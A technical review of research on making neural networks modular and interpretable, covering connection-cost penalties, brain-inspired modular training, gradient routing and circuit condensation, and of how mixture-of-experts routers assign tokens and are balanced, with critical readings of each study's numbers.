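Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what a network computes. As Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Seeing is Believing*, it doesn't change the error or the usual penalties on large weights either. Neurons in an artificial layer therefore have no real location, and their connections have no real length. In a brain, longer connections take up more space, use more energy and delay signals more. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why brains are so much more modular than artificial networks.

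The symmetry alone cannot explain the difference. The n-cut doesn't depend on the order of the neurons either, so shuffling a modular network's neurons hides its modules without making it less modular. The lack of an extra penalty on connections between modules matters more. If such a connection reduces the error even slightly, nothing in ordinary training favors removing it. A uniform penalty on weights discourages weak connections, but it penalizes connections within a module just as much as those between modules.

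### Connection costs in evolved networks

The idea of penalizing connections comes from research on evolution. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved tiny networks in simulation and concluded that selection for low connection costs causes modularity, even when the environment never changes.

A leading rival explanation was that modules evolve when goals keep changing but share subproblems. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune note in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) that this effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. It is also unclear how many natural environments change in this way, or how to design such a series of goals for training. A connection cost is much easier to add. Clune and colleagues suggested that connection costs might create the first modules, which help a population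 adapt faster, and that selection for adaptability could then strengthen this modularity.

In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that networks evolved with a connection cost were modular and hierarchical. They also performed better and adapted faster to new environments than networks evolved without the cost, which did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

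To find out why, Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks for each possible number of connections, without evolving them or testing their performance. Networks with fewer connections tended to be more modular and more hierarchical. A connection cost therefore favors sparse networks, which tend to be modular whatever the task. This is useful for producing modules, but some of the resulting structure may reflect only the small number of connections. Pruning raised the same problem in image classifiers, where it lowered the n-cut of shuffled networks too.

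### Penalizing small eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues turned their measure of clusterability into a training method. The n-cut is awkward to train on because it depends on which group each neuron belongs to, which changes in jumps. But the eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian change smoothly with the weights, and theorems called the Cheeger inequalities imply that the lower the k-th smallest eigenvalue, the more easily the graph divides into k groups.

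In the four-neuron network with two strong pairs, suppose the strong edges have weight 3 and the weak edges have weight w. The second-smallest eigenvalue is then 2w/(3 + w). It falls from 0.5 when w is 1 to about 0.29 when w is 0.5, and reaches 0 when the weak edges disappear and the network splits in two.

The method adds four operations to training:

1. Build the graph from the current weights and find its second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues.
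2. Add them to the prediction error E, so that training minimizes E + 0.1(λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄).
3. Calculate how each eigenvalue depends on the weights, using ∂λ/∂S = uuᵀ. Here S is a symmetric version of the normalized Laplacian with the same eigenvalues, and u is the eigenvector for λ, scaled to length 1.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

In step 3, the entry of uuᵀ for two neurons is the product of their values in the eigenvector u. Neurons on the same side of a division have values with the same sign. If we ignore the effect on the neurons' degrees, strengthening an edge between two neurons on the same side lowers the eigenvalue, and strengthening an edge across the division raises it.

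Calculating eigenvalues was slow, largely because of a coding problem that the researchers noticed too late. So they tested the method only on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Each row of the table gives averages over ten networks, each divided into 12 groups.

| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruning | N-cut | N-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
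|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

With pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut by 1.6 and widened the gap between the trained networks and their shuffles from 0.32 to 0.80. But the error rate rose from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, a larger loss than the paper's phrase "little accuracy" suggests. Without pruning, accuracy did not fall, but the trained networks were harder to divide than their shuffles. The penalty had evidently changed the sizes of the weights in a way that made almost any arrangement easier to cut. The experiment did not test what the groups did, so it does not show whether they were easier to understand.

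### Starting from clusterable weights

A cheaper method changes only the initial weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of c tags at random. They multiplied every weight between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and every weight between neurons with the same tag by

1 + (1 − β)(c − 1)

This scaling keeps the average size of the weights the same. With ten tags and β = 0.6, it multiplies weights between different tags by 0.6 and weights within a tag by 4.6, so connections within a tag start out nearly eight times as strong as the others. Training then continues as usual.

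In fully connected networks trained on images of digits and clothing, this made the final network more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled versions of itself, with no loss of accuracy. The effect was strongest with pruning and much weaker in convolutional networks, including the largest model tested, a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. These networks used a milder β of 0.8, so the results don't show that the convolutional architecture caused the weaker effect.

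Here, too, they measured only clusterability and accuracy. The groups exist before training starts, so part of the final structure may be left over from the initial weights.

### Giving every neuron a location

Liu and colleagues called their method brain-inspired modular training. It gives artificial neurons the locations they lack:

1. Place the neurons of each layer along a line, and stack the lines to form a flat diagram of the network. Define the length of a connection as d = A|x₁ − x₂| + y, where x₁ and x₂ are the horizontal positions of its two neurons, between 0 and 1, and y is the distance between layers.
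2. Add a charge for each weight in proportion to its length, so that training minimizes E + λ Σ d|w|, plus a similar charge for biases. The setting λ determines how much connections cost.
3. Every few hundred steps, take the most strongly connected neurons in each layer. Swap each with whichever neuron in the same layer would lower the total charge most, if any swap would lower it.

With A = 2 and y = 0.5, the penalty per unit of weight is 0.5 for a connection straight to the next layer and 2.5 for one from one end of a layer to the opposite end of the next. If A is zero, every connection has the same length and the method reduces to L1 regularization, a standard penalty on the absolute size of weights. Because of the symmetry described above, the swaps leave the output unchanged, but they help the network escape layouts in which two closely linked neurons are stuck far apart.

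On small problems, the trained networks were easier to understand. One network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs, and it split into two parallel parts with no visible links. Another had to compute √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and one of its layers shrank to a single active neuron whose activity closely tracked the quantity under the square root. A network that separated two crescents of points ended up with six useful hidden neurons, and Liu and colleagues could write out its entire calculation as a formula.

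On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, so the network made about a third more errors. On three problems with formulas, the error rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11 but stayed small. The method also worked on a two-layer transformer with hidden states of only 32 entries. Every experiment ran on an ordinary processor within two hours, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works at larger scales.

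### Three modules that depend on each other

One of their experiments shows why visible separation is not enough. The network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. After training, its diagram looked like a tree with three separate roots, which appeared to be three parallel modules.

| Module removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A | 15.25% |
| B | 29.33% |
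| C | 33.67% |

Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting that corrects errors. But if each module could do the sum alone, removing one would do no harm, because the other two would still agree. More likely, each module provides partial evidence, and only the combined scores single out the right answer. Two of the modules arranged the numbers in a circle, which would fit this explanation. Either way, a researcher who studied only one module could not explain how the network adds.

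The layout was also sensitive to the initial weights. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to them noticeably changed the later layers. Different random starts gave different sets of modules, though the number of modules was usually odd. Only some features of such a diagram therefore reflect the task, and the rest are specific to one training run.

### Does the layout help automated searches?

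*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests whether brain-inspired modular training helps a program find circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. All the networks classified handwritten digits. To find neurons that detect closed loops, the program compared pairs of digits such as 3 and 8. It ran the network on a 3, replaced one neuron's activation with its value for an 8, and measured how far the output moved toward the output for an 8. The neurons with the largest effect formed the circuit. A second search looked for neurons that detect straight lines.

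The "output gap" below is the difference between the output scores of the circuit and those of the whole network, so lower is better.

| Training | Output gap, loops | Output gap, lines | Search time, loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s |
| Brain-inspired | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s |

The figures support a weaker conclusion than Nainani's claim that the method significantly improves circuit discovery. Most of the improvement over ordinary training also appears with the plain L1 penalty, which doesn't assign neurons locations. For straight lines, the difference between the method and the plain L1 penalty is well within the margin of error. The search for loops was less than 2 percent faster than in the ordinary network. A penalty on weights may also shrink all of a network's output scores, which would reduce the gap even if the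 circuit were no better.

Swapping neurons raised the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower. The circuits contained fewer connections, but the test did not show that people could explain them more easily. Nainani warns that limiting a network to fewer connections could even make its remaining neurons polysemantic.

### Modules for directions of movement

Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, provides better evidence of function. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* applies the same idea to networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, which moved an agent around small grids. The agent had to either reach a goal in a two- or three-dimensional grid while avoiding moving obstacles, or go to the correct one of two keys.

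The researchers replaced the penalty d|w| with a logarithm, roughly log(1 + d|w|), to favor a few strong connections over many weak ones. For connections of length 1, two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of 2 has a penalty of 1.10. Under the original rule, the total penalty would be 2 in both cases.

Separate modules formed for different axes of movement, such as left–right and up–down. The researchers tested them by setting all of a module's parameters to a large negative value, which effectively disabled it. In one three-dimensional network, disabling a module cut forward and backward moves by 83 percent. In a network that looked for keys, disabling another cut up and down moves by 95 percent. In the obstacle tasks, disabling a module made the agent reach the goal less often but did not increase the share of its actions that ended in failure, so the remaining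 modules still worked sensibly.

The modules were less separate in a network with a lower connection penalty, where disabling the left–right module reduced left–right moves by only 42 percent. In the key task, both modules still shared the input that identified the correct key, even with the highest penalties.

When modules first appeared, the average reward had fallen by 11.4 percent in the two-dimensional obstacle task, 12.5 percent in the three-dimensional one and 0.8 percent in the key task. Training took 17 percent longer, but it reduced the number of parameters in the final networks by about 90 percent or more.

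The clearest practical benefit came from a network trained to play Pong, which did not divide into modules. Its sparse diagram showed that it relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle, a shortcut that works only because this opponent always follows the ball. The researchers removed that input and retrained the network with little loss in performance. Others had already reported the flaw, so this was more a check on the method than a discovery, but the diagram did help people understand and correct the network.

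### Penalties between preset clusters

Another approach is to choose the groups in advance and discourage connections between them. Golechha, Cope and Schoots tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024). Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues extended it to transformers as large as GPT-2 Small in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), an earlier version of their study of clusters in pretrained models. Golechha withdrew the 2024 preprint in July 2025, a day after the last revision of the longer paper, which had probably made it redundant.

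The method in effect minimizes E − λC, where C is the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside its clusters, a score the researchers also used for pretrained models. It takes little compute because it needs no eigenvalues or swaps. Golechha and colleagues report no drop in overall performance on the tasks they studied.

They tested what each cluster does by turning off all the others. In a digit classifier with four clusters, a single cluster could still recognize some of the digits well. They also pruned the CIFAR-10 classifier separately for each class and counted the remaining parameters. The ordinary network needed 61 percent more parameters on average than the clustered one. For digits, the average across the ten classes was about 38 percent more. The clustered network therefore leaves less to examine for each class, but these counts do not show that what remains is easier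 to explain.

The results for language models are harder to interpret. For each prompt, the researchers counted how many of the four clusters failed to give the right answer when the other three were turned off. All four failed for about 30 percent of prompts in the ordinary model but only about 1 percent in the modular one. The researchers take this as a sign that the modular model needs fewer clusters per prompt. But if only one cluster fails, each of the other three can give the right answer alone. That looks like redundancy, or like a layer that matters little because the model relies mostly on its other parts. If the clusters were specialized, most of them should fail on any given prompt.

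A small clustered transformer trained on modular addition appeared to learn the same algorithm that other researchers had found in ordinary networks. Golechha and colleagues argue that the clustered network is easier to interpret because there are fewer possible circuits to search. The argument is reasonable, but they did not measure how much easier interpretation became.

### Confining chosen data to chosen weights

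All of these methods leave the network to decide what each part does. *Gradient Routing*, by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), lets the researcher decide. The method blocks some of the gradients that training follows, depending on the data:

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

Here a is a neuron's activation, and m is a mask that the researcher sets to 1 or 0 for each piece of data. The function "stop" passes the activation forward unchanged but lets no gradient back through it. x equals a for either value of m, so the mask does not change the network's output. But when m is 0, no gradient from that data passes back through the neuron to change the weights that produce a.

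Cloud and colleagues first tested routing on a network that compressed images of digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that kept the code sparse. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is strong evidence of separation, because the new decoder could have used any information about 0 to 4 that remained in that half. Without routing, a code learned from only one set of digits still works well for the other.

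In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single entry of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. The same entry also became associated with words such as "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Texas", which they had not routed. Adding a number to that entry made the model write about California. They call this effect absorption. Their explanation is that once a part of the network has learned something from the routed data, it also helps with related data, so training does less to teach the same thing to the rest of the network.

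Absorption matters because labels are rarely complete. The researchers trained a model of 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to confine what it learned from stories about forests to extra neurons, which they later deleted. When they labeled only some of the forest stories, this removed the model's ability on such stories more thoroughly than leaving the labeled ones out of training. When they labeled all of them, leaving them out was more robust. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

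The largest model had 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The table shows how much the model's loss rose. An increase of 0.69 means the model gives the correct token, on average, half its former probability.

| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
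|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, excluding the routed words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deleting the neurons hurt performance on general text more than on biology, so they were not a separate module for virology. After 32 steps of further training on general text, followed by an attempt to restore the biology with two examples, general ability returned almost completely, but some of the loss in biology remained. The method made the biology knowledge harder to recover, and the researchers knew where it was because they had trained the network to store it there. They did not show that the neurons' computations were easier to understand.

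### Concentrating one behavior

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts from an already trained language model and concentrates one behavior in fewer of the connections between its attention heads, feed-forward layers, input and output.

1. Rank the connections by their estimated effect on the behavior.
2. Cut the weakest 30 percent. A cut connection carries the signal from a similar prompt with a different answer.
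3. Train a small set of added weights so that the model's output through the remaining connections matches the original output.
4. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the behavior falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5 percent. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

The study covers four behaviors in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of 32 cases, the circuit found after the added training was smaller than the one the best standard method found in the unmodified model. Across all runs, it was smaller by an average factor of 8.1. The same search without the added training gave circuits 7.4 times as large, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. Perplexity on a separate collection of text rose by a median of 9 percent.

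The condensed circuits were necessary for their behaviors. Removing the circuit for continuing a repeated sequence lowered median accuracy from 100 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random connections lowered it only to 96 percent. Each lesion was tested only on the behavior that the removed circuit serves, so the results do not establish a double dissociation.

Some evidence also suggests that the circuits were easier to understand. Earlier researchers had identified the roles of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to work out which of two people received something. The condensed circuit for this task had 24 heads, 17 of them with known roles, while a comparable circuit in the unmodified model had 61 heads, 25 of them with known roles. Nineteen of the condensed circuits were small enough to test every subset of their connections, and in 11 of these, none of the connections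 could be left out.

But Senthil Kumar writes that "small does not mean independent". Across 48 runs, every circuit, even those with only three connections, had pairs of connections where removing both had a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

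## How a router assigns tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts layer is divided into separate experts from the start, whereas researchers who want modules in a dense network have to search for them or change how the network trains. The layer's router determines which experts process each token. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so what it specializes in depends on how the router assigns tokens.

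The router is usually a single matrix, R, with one row of weights for each expert. An expert's score is the dot product of its row with the token's hidden state x, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, a router might have two experts, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and send each token to the expert with the higher score. A token with hidden state (2, 1) gets scores of 2 and 1 and goes to expert 1. A token with hidden state (−2, 1) gets scores of −2 and 1 and goes to expert 2.

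### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Because the router is linear, the difference between two tokens' scores is R(xᵢ − xⱼ), which depends only on the difference between their hidden states. If that difference is small, so is the difference in scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, make this precise with a bound:

‖Rxᵢ − Rxⱼ‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ ‖Π(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖

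Here Π keeps the part of a vector that lies along the main directions of a sample of hidden states, and I − Π keeps the rest. The factor ‖RΠ‖ is the most the router can stretch a vector along those directions. The scores of two tokens differ by at most this factor times the distance between their hidden states along those directions, plus a remainder that is small if the hidden states lie mostly along them.

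Tokens with very different hidden states can still get the same scores, so the converse of the bound does not hold. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router maps a hidden state of 2,048 numbers to 128 scores, so the hidden state can change in at least 1,920 independent directions without changing any score.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared the distance between hidden states with the distance between router scores in the middle layers of five MoE models, using every pair of tokens within 16 web texts. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, but tokens with different hidden states sometimes had similar scores too. Among 100 web texts and 100 mathematical texts, those with similar average hidden states also used similar experts. Hidden states tended to be less similar when a web text was paired with a mathematical one, which gives a simple reason why different subjects can use different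 experts.

The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The triangle contradicts "necessary". "Sufficient" is also slightly too strong, because the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores, and a tiny change in the hidden state can move an expert into or out of that group. In one test, the researchers kept only the 1,200 main directions of hidden states that had 2,048. The top expert usually stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40 percent of tokens.

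### How the rows take shape

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva explain in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) how training gives each row its direction. When a token goes to an expert, the training step adds multiples of the token's hidden state to that expert's row and to the weights leading into each of the expert's neurons. Over time, the row and the expert both accumulate traces of the same tokens.

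If so, a high router score should go with strong activity inside the expert. Ahrac and colleagues found this in three MoE models, using the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. They also removed the part of each chosen expert's input that lies along its router row, while keeping the choice of experts fixed. In 15 of the 16 layers of OLMoE, an open MoE model, this raised prediction error 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction from the same expert's weights. The direction that selects an expert therefore also carries information that the expert uses.

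In one experiment on a model with about a billion parameters, a simple rule replaced the learned router. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it had received, and each token went to the experts whose averages were most similar to its own hidden state, with a small adjustment to keep the experts equally busy. Perplexity rose only modestly, so much of what a router learns appears to be a summary of the tokens its experts have already processed.

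### Why routing collapses without balancing

The same mechanism makes routing unstable. An expert that receives no tokens learns nothing. In models that apply softmax only to the chosen experts' scores, the router's weights for that expert also get no gradient from the prediction error, so ordinary training doesn't steer tokens toward it. Meanwhile, the experts in use keep improving and the router selects them more often, a feedback loop that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017.

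In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained a model without any balancing. In the first MoE layer, every token initially went to the same expert. Later a second expert began to receive some tokens, but the others remained "dead weights" that took up memory. Within a few billion tokens of training, the model predicted text worse than one trained with balancing.

The usual remedy is the load-balancing loss, an extra penalty that training minimizes along with the prediction error. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the standard form:

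L = α N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i. α sets the weight of balance relative to prediction and is commonly 0.01.

With four experts and perfect balance, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.25, and the penalty before multiplying by α is 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1. If fᵢ and Pᵢ are both 0.7 for one expert and 0.1 for each of the others, the penalty is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03) = 2.08. If one expert gets every token with probability 1, the penalty is 4.

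The formula needs both quantities because token counts have no useful gradient. A very small change in the router's weights usually doesn't change which expert each token goes to, but the probabilities change smoothly. Training therefore treats each fᵢ as a fixed number and pushes probability away from the experts with the largest shares of tokens.

### Removing what all tokens have in common

Hidden states in the same layer often have a large component in common, which can make the router distribute tokens unevenly across experts. In the two-expert example, adding the vector (0, 5) to both tokens' hidden states changes them to (2, 6) and (−2, 6). The first token then scores 2 for expert 1 and 6 for expert 2, and the second scores −2 and 6, so both go to expert 2. The tokens still differ by the same amount, but the common vector favors expert 2 so strongly that this difference no longer affects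 which expert is chosen.

Changing the rows to (1, c) and (0, c), for any number c, separates the tokens again. The first token's scores are now 2 + 6c and 6c, so it goes to expert 1. The second token's are −2 + 6c and 6c, so it goes to expert 2. The common vector now adds the same amount to both scores. The load-balancing penalty, before multiplying by α, falls from about 1.98 to 1.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a general version of this. They write each hidden state as μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all tokens and the individual parts ξᵢ average out to zero. They use a simplified loss, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and perfect equality, and assume that all scores are small. Softmax is then almost linear, and an expert's probability is roughly

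1/N + (score − average score)/N

Averaging this over all tokens cancels the individual parts and leaves only the effect of μ. The experts' average probabilities are therefore equal only if μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. In that case, μ has no influence on routing, because softmax and top-k selection depend only on differences between scores.

The proof covers a router trained only for balance, and the paper predicts that real training will weaken the influence of μ without removing it. It reports signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which it describes as trained with a load-balancing loss. From about the middle of the model onward, hidden states became more alike with depth, but router scores did not, and the router's rows had little weight along the common direction. Trinity-Mini, which has no such loss, did not show this pattern.

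That comparison is weak evidence about the loss because the two models also had different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. The hidden states in Trinity-Mini also did not grow more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight, a second pair of models, share an architecture but again differ in both the optimizer and the balancing method.

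Ahrac and colleagues varied the balancing more directly by training two copies of a model with about a billion parameters from the same starting weights. One copy used a load-balancing loss and a small penalty on large scores, and the other used the bias method described below. In the three layers they measured, the average cosine similarity between the router's rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias method. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Their explanation is that the loss changes every row by some multiple of every token's hidden state, whichever experts the token used, so all rows pick up the same average component.

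They conclude that the loss erodes specialization, but rows can become more similar without making routing less precise. In the example, as c rises from 0.5 to 1, the cosine similarity between (1, c) and (0, c) rises from 0.45 to 0.71, but the router separates the two tokens equally well. Routing becomes less precise only if the differences between the rows also shrink, which cosine similarity alone does not measure.

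### Balancing with a bias

The bias method leaves the prediction error as the only source of gradients for the router. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give each expert an adjustable number, its bias, and repeat three steps:

1. Add each expert's bias to its score and choose the k experts with the highest totals.
2. Weight the chosen experts' outputs by their original scores, without the biases.
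3. After each batch, raise the bias of every expert that received fewer tokens than average by 0.001, and lower the bias of every expert that received more by the same amount.

The biases can cancel the effect of a common vector without changing the rows. In the example, the vector (0, 5) raises expert 2's score by 5, so a bias of −5 on that expert sends the tokens to different experts again. This may be another reason the router in Trinity-Mini did not suppress the common direction.

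In a model with 3 billion parameters, replacing the load-balancing loss with a bias reduced perplexity slightly, from 7.97 to 7.92. With the loss, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 52 percent more tokens than it would under perfect balance, compared with 4 percent more with the bias. Later results are mixed. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of MoE design, reports that balancing settings made little difference within a certain range. The worst setting combined a very weak loss with no bias, but adding a bias hurt performance when there were many experts.

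### Small batches and large ones

The number of texts the loss covers at once also matters. Developers train large models on many processors in parallel, and each processor handles a small batch of perhaps a few texts. Most training software calculates the load-balancing loss separately for each small batch and then averages the results. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires the router to spread tokens evenly across experts almost within each text.

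Suppose half of the training data is computer code and half is fiction, and a layer has two experts for each. Over a large mixed batch, every expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the penalty is at its minimum of 1. In a small batch of only code, two experts get half of the tokens each and the other two get none. If the router's probabilities match these shares, the penalty is 4 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. Training then pushes the router to send code to the fiction experts, even though the load is balanced across the training data as a whole.

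The proof about common vectors suggests the same conclusion. In a batch of only code, whatever marks a token as code is part of the component all the tokens share, and balancing makes the router less likely to use that component.

Qiu and colleagues fixed this by adding up the token counts from all processors before calculating the loss. The table shows some of their results. "Texts" is the number of 4,096-token sequences over which the method enforces balance, and the last column is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

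| Total parameters | Method | Texts | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | Loss | 4 | 8.17 | 41.6% |
| 3.4 billion | Loss | 512 | 8.04 | 43.5% |
| 3.4 billion | Bias | 4 | 8.52 | 41.3% |
| 3.4 billion | Bias | 512 | 8.08 | 42.7% |
| 15 billion | Loss | 16 | 5.78 | 60.0% |
| 15 billion | Loss | 512 | 5.60 | 60.8% |

The bias method also needed large batches, so removing the loss does not solve the problem by itself. Weakening the loss does not solve it either. With four texts at a time, reducing α to an eighth of its usual value lowered perplexity only from 8.17 to 8.16.

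Larger batches also give a more reliable estimate of how busy each expert is, which could explain the improvement even if subject matter played no part. A control experiment tested this by drawing random tokens from the whole large batch, but only as many as a small batch contains. Perplexity was 8.04, the same as with the full large batch, so the improvement came from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens.

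Large-batch balancing also changed which experts the model used. With small batches, the model used its experts about equally on code, mathematics and fiction, and no expert handled more than 15 percent of the tokens in any of them. With large batches, many experts handled more than 20 percent of the tokens in mathematical text. Qiu and colleagues suggest that small-batch balancing partly explains why earlier studies found so little specialization by subject. However, they measured only how often the model selected each expert, not whether its performance on mathematics depended on those experts.

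The choice of batch matters most early in training. In a run of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.38 with small batches throughout and 7.20 with large ones. Switching from small to large after 10,000 steps gave 7.28, so using small batches for only the first tenth of training caused more than a third of the increase in perplexity. Large-batch balancing is slightly slower, by about 6 percent in the largest model, because some processors have more work than others at any given moment. Later models use it anyway, including the one in *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) and EMO, which needs it to keep each document within a limited pool of experts.

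### Patterns that are hard to interpret

A researcher can understand how routing works and still not know what a particular expert is for. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give three examples of routing that is hard to interpret.

The first uses 30 questions from a mathematics competition and solutions written by 60 models, which are called authors here. The researchers ran the solutions through three MoE models and recorded, for each solution, the smallest set of experts that handled 80 percent of the work in a layer. The overlap between two solutions is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Solutions to the same question by different authors overlapped by about 60 percent, as did solutions to different questions by the same author. Two solutions to the same question by the same author overlapped far more.

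An author's writing style therefore affects routing about as much as the question does. This is surprising if experts stand for mathematical topics, but the routing could still have a readable meaning, because people can recognize style too. The 60 percent overlap is also hard to judge without knowing how large the sets were, since two random sets that each contain three quarters of a layer's experts would overlap by 60 percent.

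In the second example, the researchers gave a model called Ling-mini three pairs of prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain language and in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts to process both prompts in each pair. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs but diverged sharply for others. The researchers conclude that expert use on a prompt does not reliably predict expert use during the answer.

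A much larger test suggests instead that a prompt does help predict which experts the answer will use. *ELDR* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts used for the prompt with those used for the answer, for 1,000 requests in each of six combinations of model and request type. The average correlation was 0.69, against 0.18 when it paired prompts with answers to other requests. The ELDR system uses this relationship to run similar requests on the same machine, so that the machine loads fewer experts at each step. This reduced the typical time per generated token by 5 to 15 percent on average, without changing the models' output.

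Both results can be true because the studies used different kinds of prompts. Choi and colleagues used requests in several languages and on subjects from law to computer code, and such prompts usually resemble their answers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick chose prompts that were almost alike but called for different answers. A request in English for an answer in another language is still English text, and its hidden states will mostly reflect that. The prompt is therefore a good guide only to broad differences between requests.

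In the third example, the last layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to process two prompts, a very hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. To test the extent of this overlap, the researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen by their use on one handwritten paragraph. The average prediction error rose by less than 10 percent on prompts about four different topics. It rose substantially on the model's answers, so the removed experts did matter for generating text.

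This collapse may be specific to gpt-oss-20b, which begins its reasoning with much the same words whatever the prompt. The researchers suspect that its last layers are already preparing that standard opening. The collapse weakened when they removed the formatting that marks the text as part of a chat, and they did not find a comparable one in ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning before answering.

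### Is routing as hard to explain as hidden states?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick infer from these cases that understanding expert specialization is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, a problem nobody has solved even for dense models. They argue that hidden states determine routing, so any explanation of routing must also explain hidden states. They add that understanding specialization may be even harder, because different hidden states can lead to the same experts.

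Routing could have a simple explanation even if it depends on the whole hidden state. A thermostat's behavior depends on the motion of all the air molecules around it, but only through the temperature, so we can explain why the heating came on without tracking the molecules. Similarly, the router might use only a small and simple part of the hidden state. If so, routing is easier to explain when different hidden states lead to the same experts, because the router is discarding information.

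*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits a token's hidden state x into control, which the router uses, and content, which it doesn't. Control is the component of x in the space spanned by the router's rows. Content is at right angles to every row, so it adds zero to every score. If the rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a token with hidden state (2, 1, 7) has control (2, 1, 0) and content (0, 0, 7). Changing the 7 to any other number would not change the routing, but the chosen expert receives all three numbers.

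The split is exact, but control can include components that don't affect the choice of expert. For example, with the rows (1, c) and (0, c), the common vector (0, 5) counts as control even though it raises both scores equally.

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six MoE models with 7 to 106 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers to predict the top-scoring expert from each part. Control predicted the expert in its own layer with about 99 percent accuracy, as it must, but the expert in the next layer with only about 35 percent. Content predicted the next layer's expert with 65 to 75 percent accuracy. They interpret this to mean that experts turn the content of one layer into the control of the next, so that each layer sorts tokens by different properties.

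A token's language, identity and position in the text were easier to recover from content than from control, especially in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that these properties do not drive routing there. But content is much larger than control. In gpt-oss-20b, content has at least 2,848 dimensions and control has at most 32, so a classifier would probably recover almost any property better from content. Comparing control with random subspaces of the same size would be fairer.

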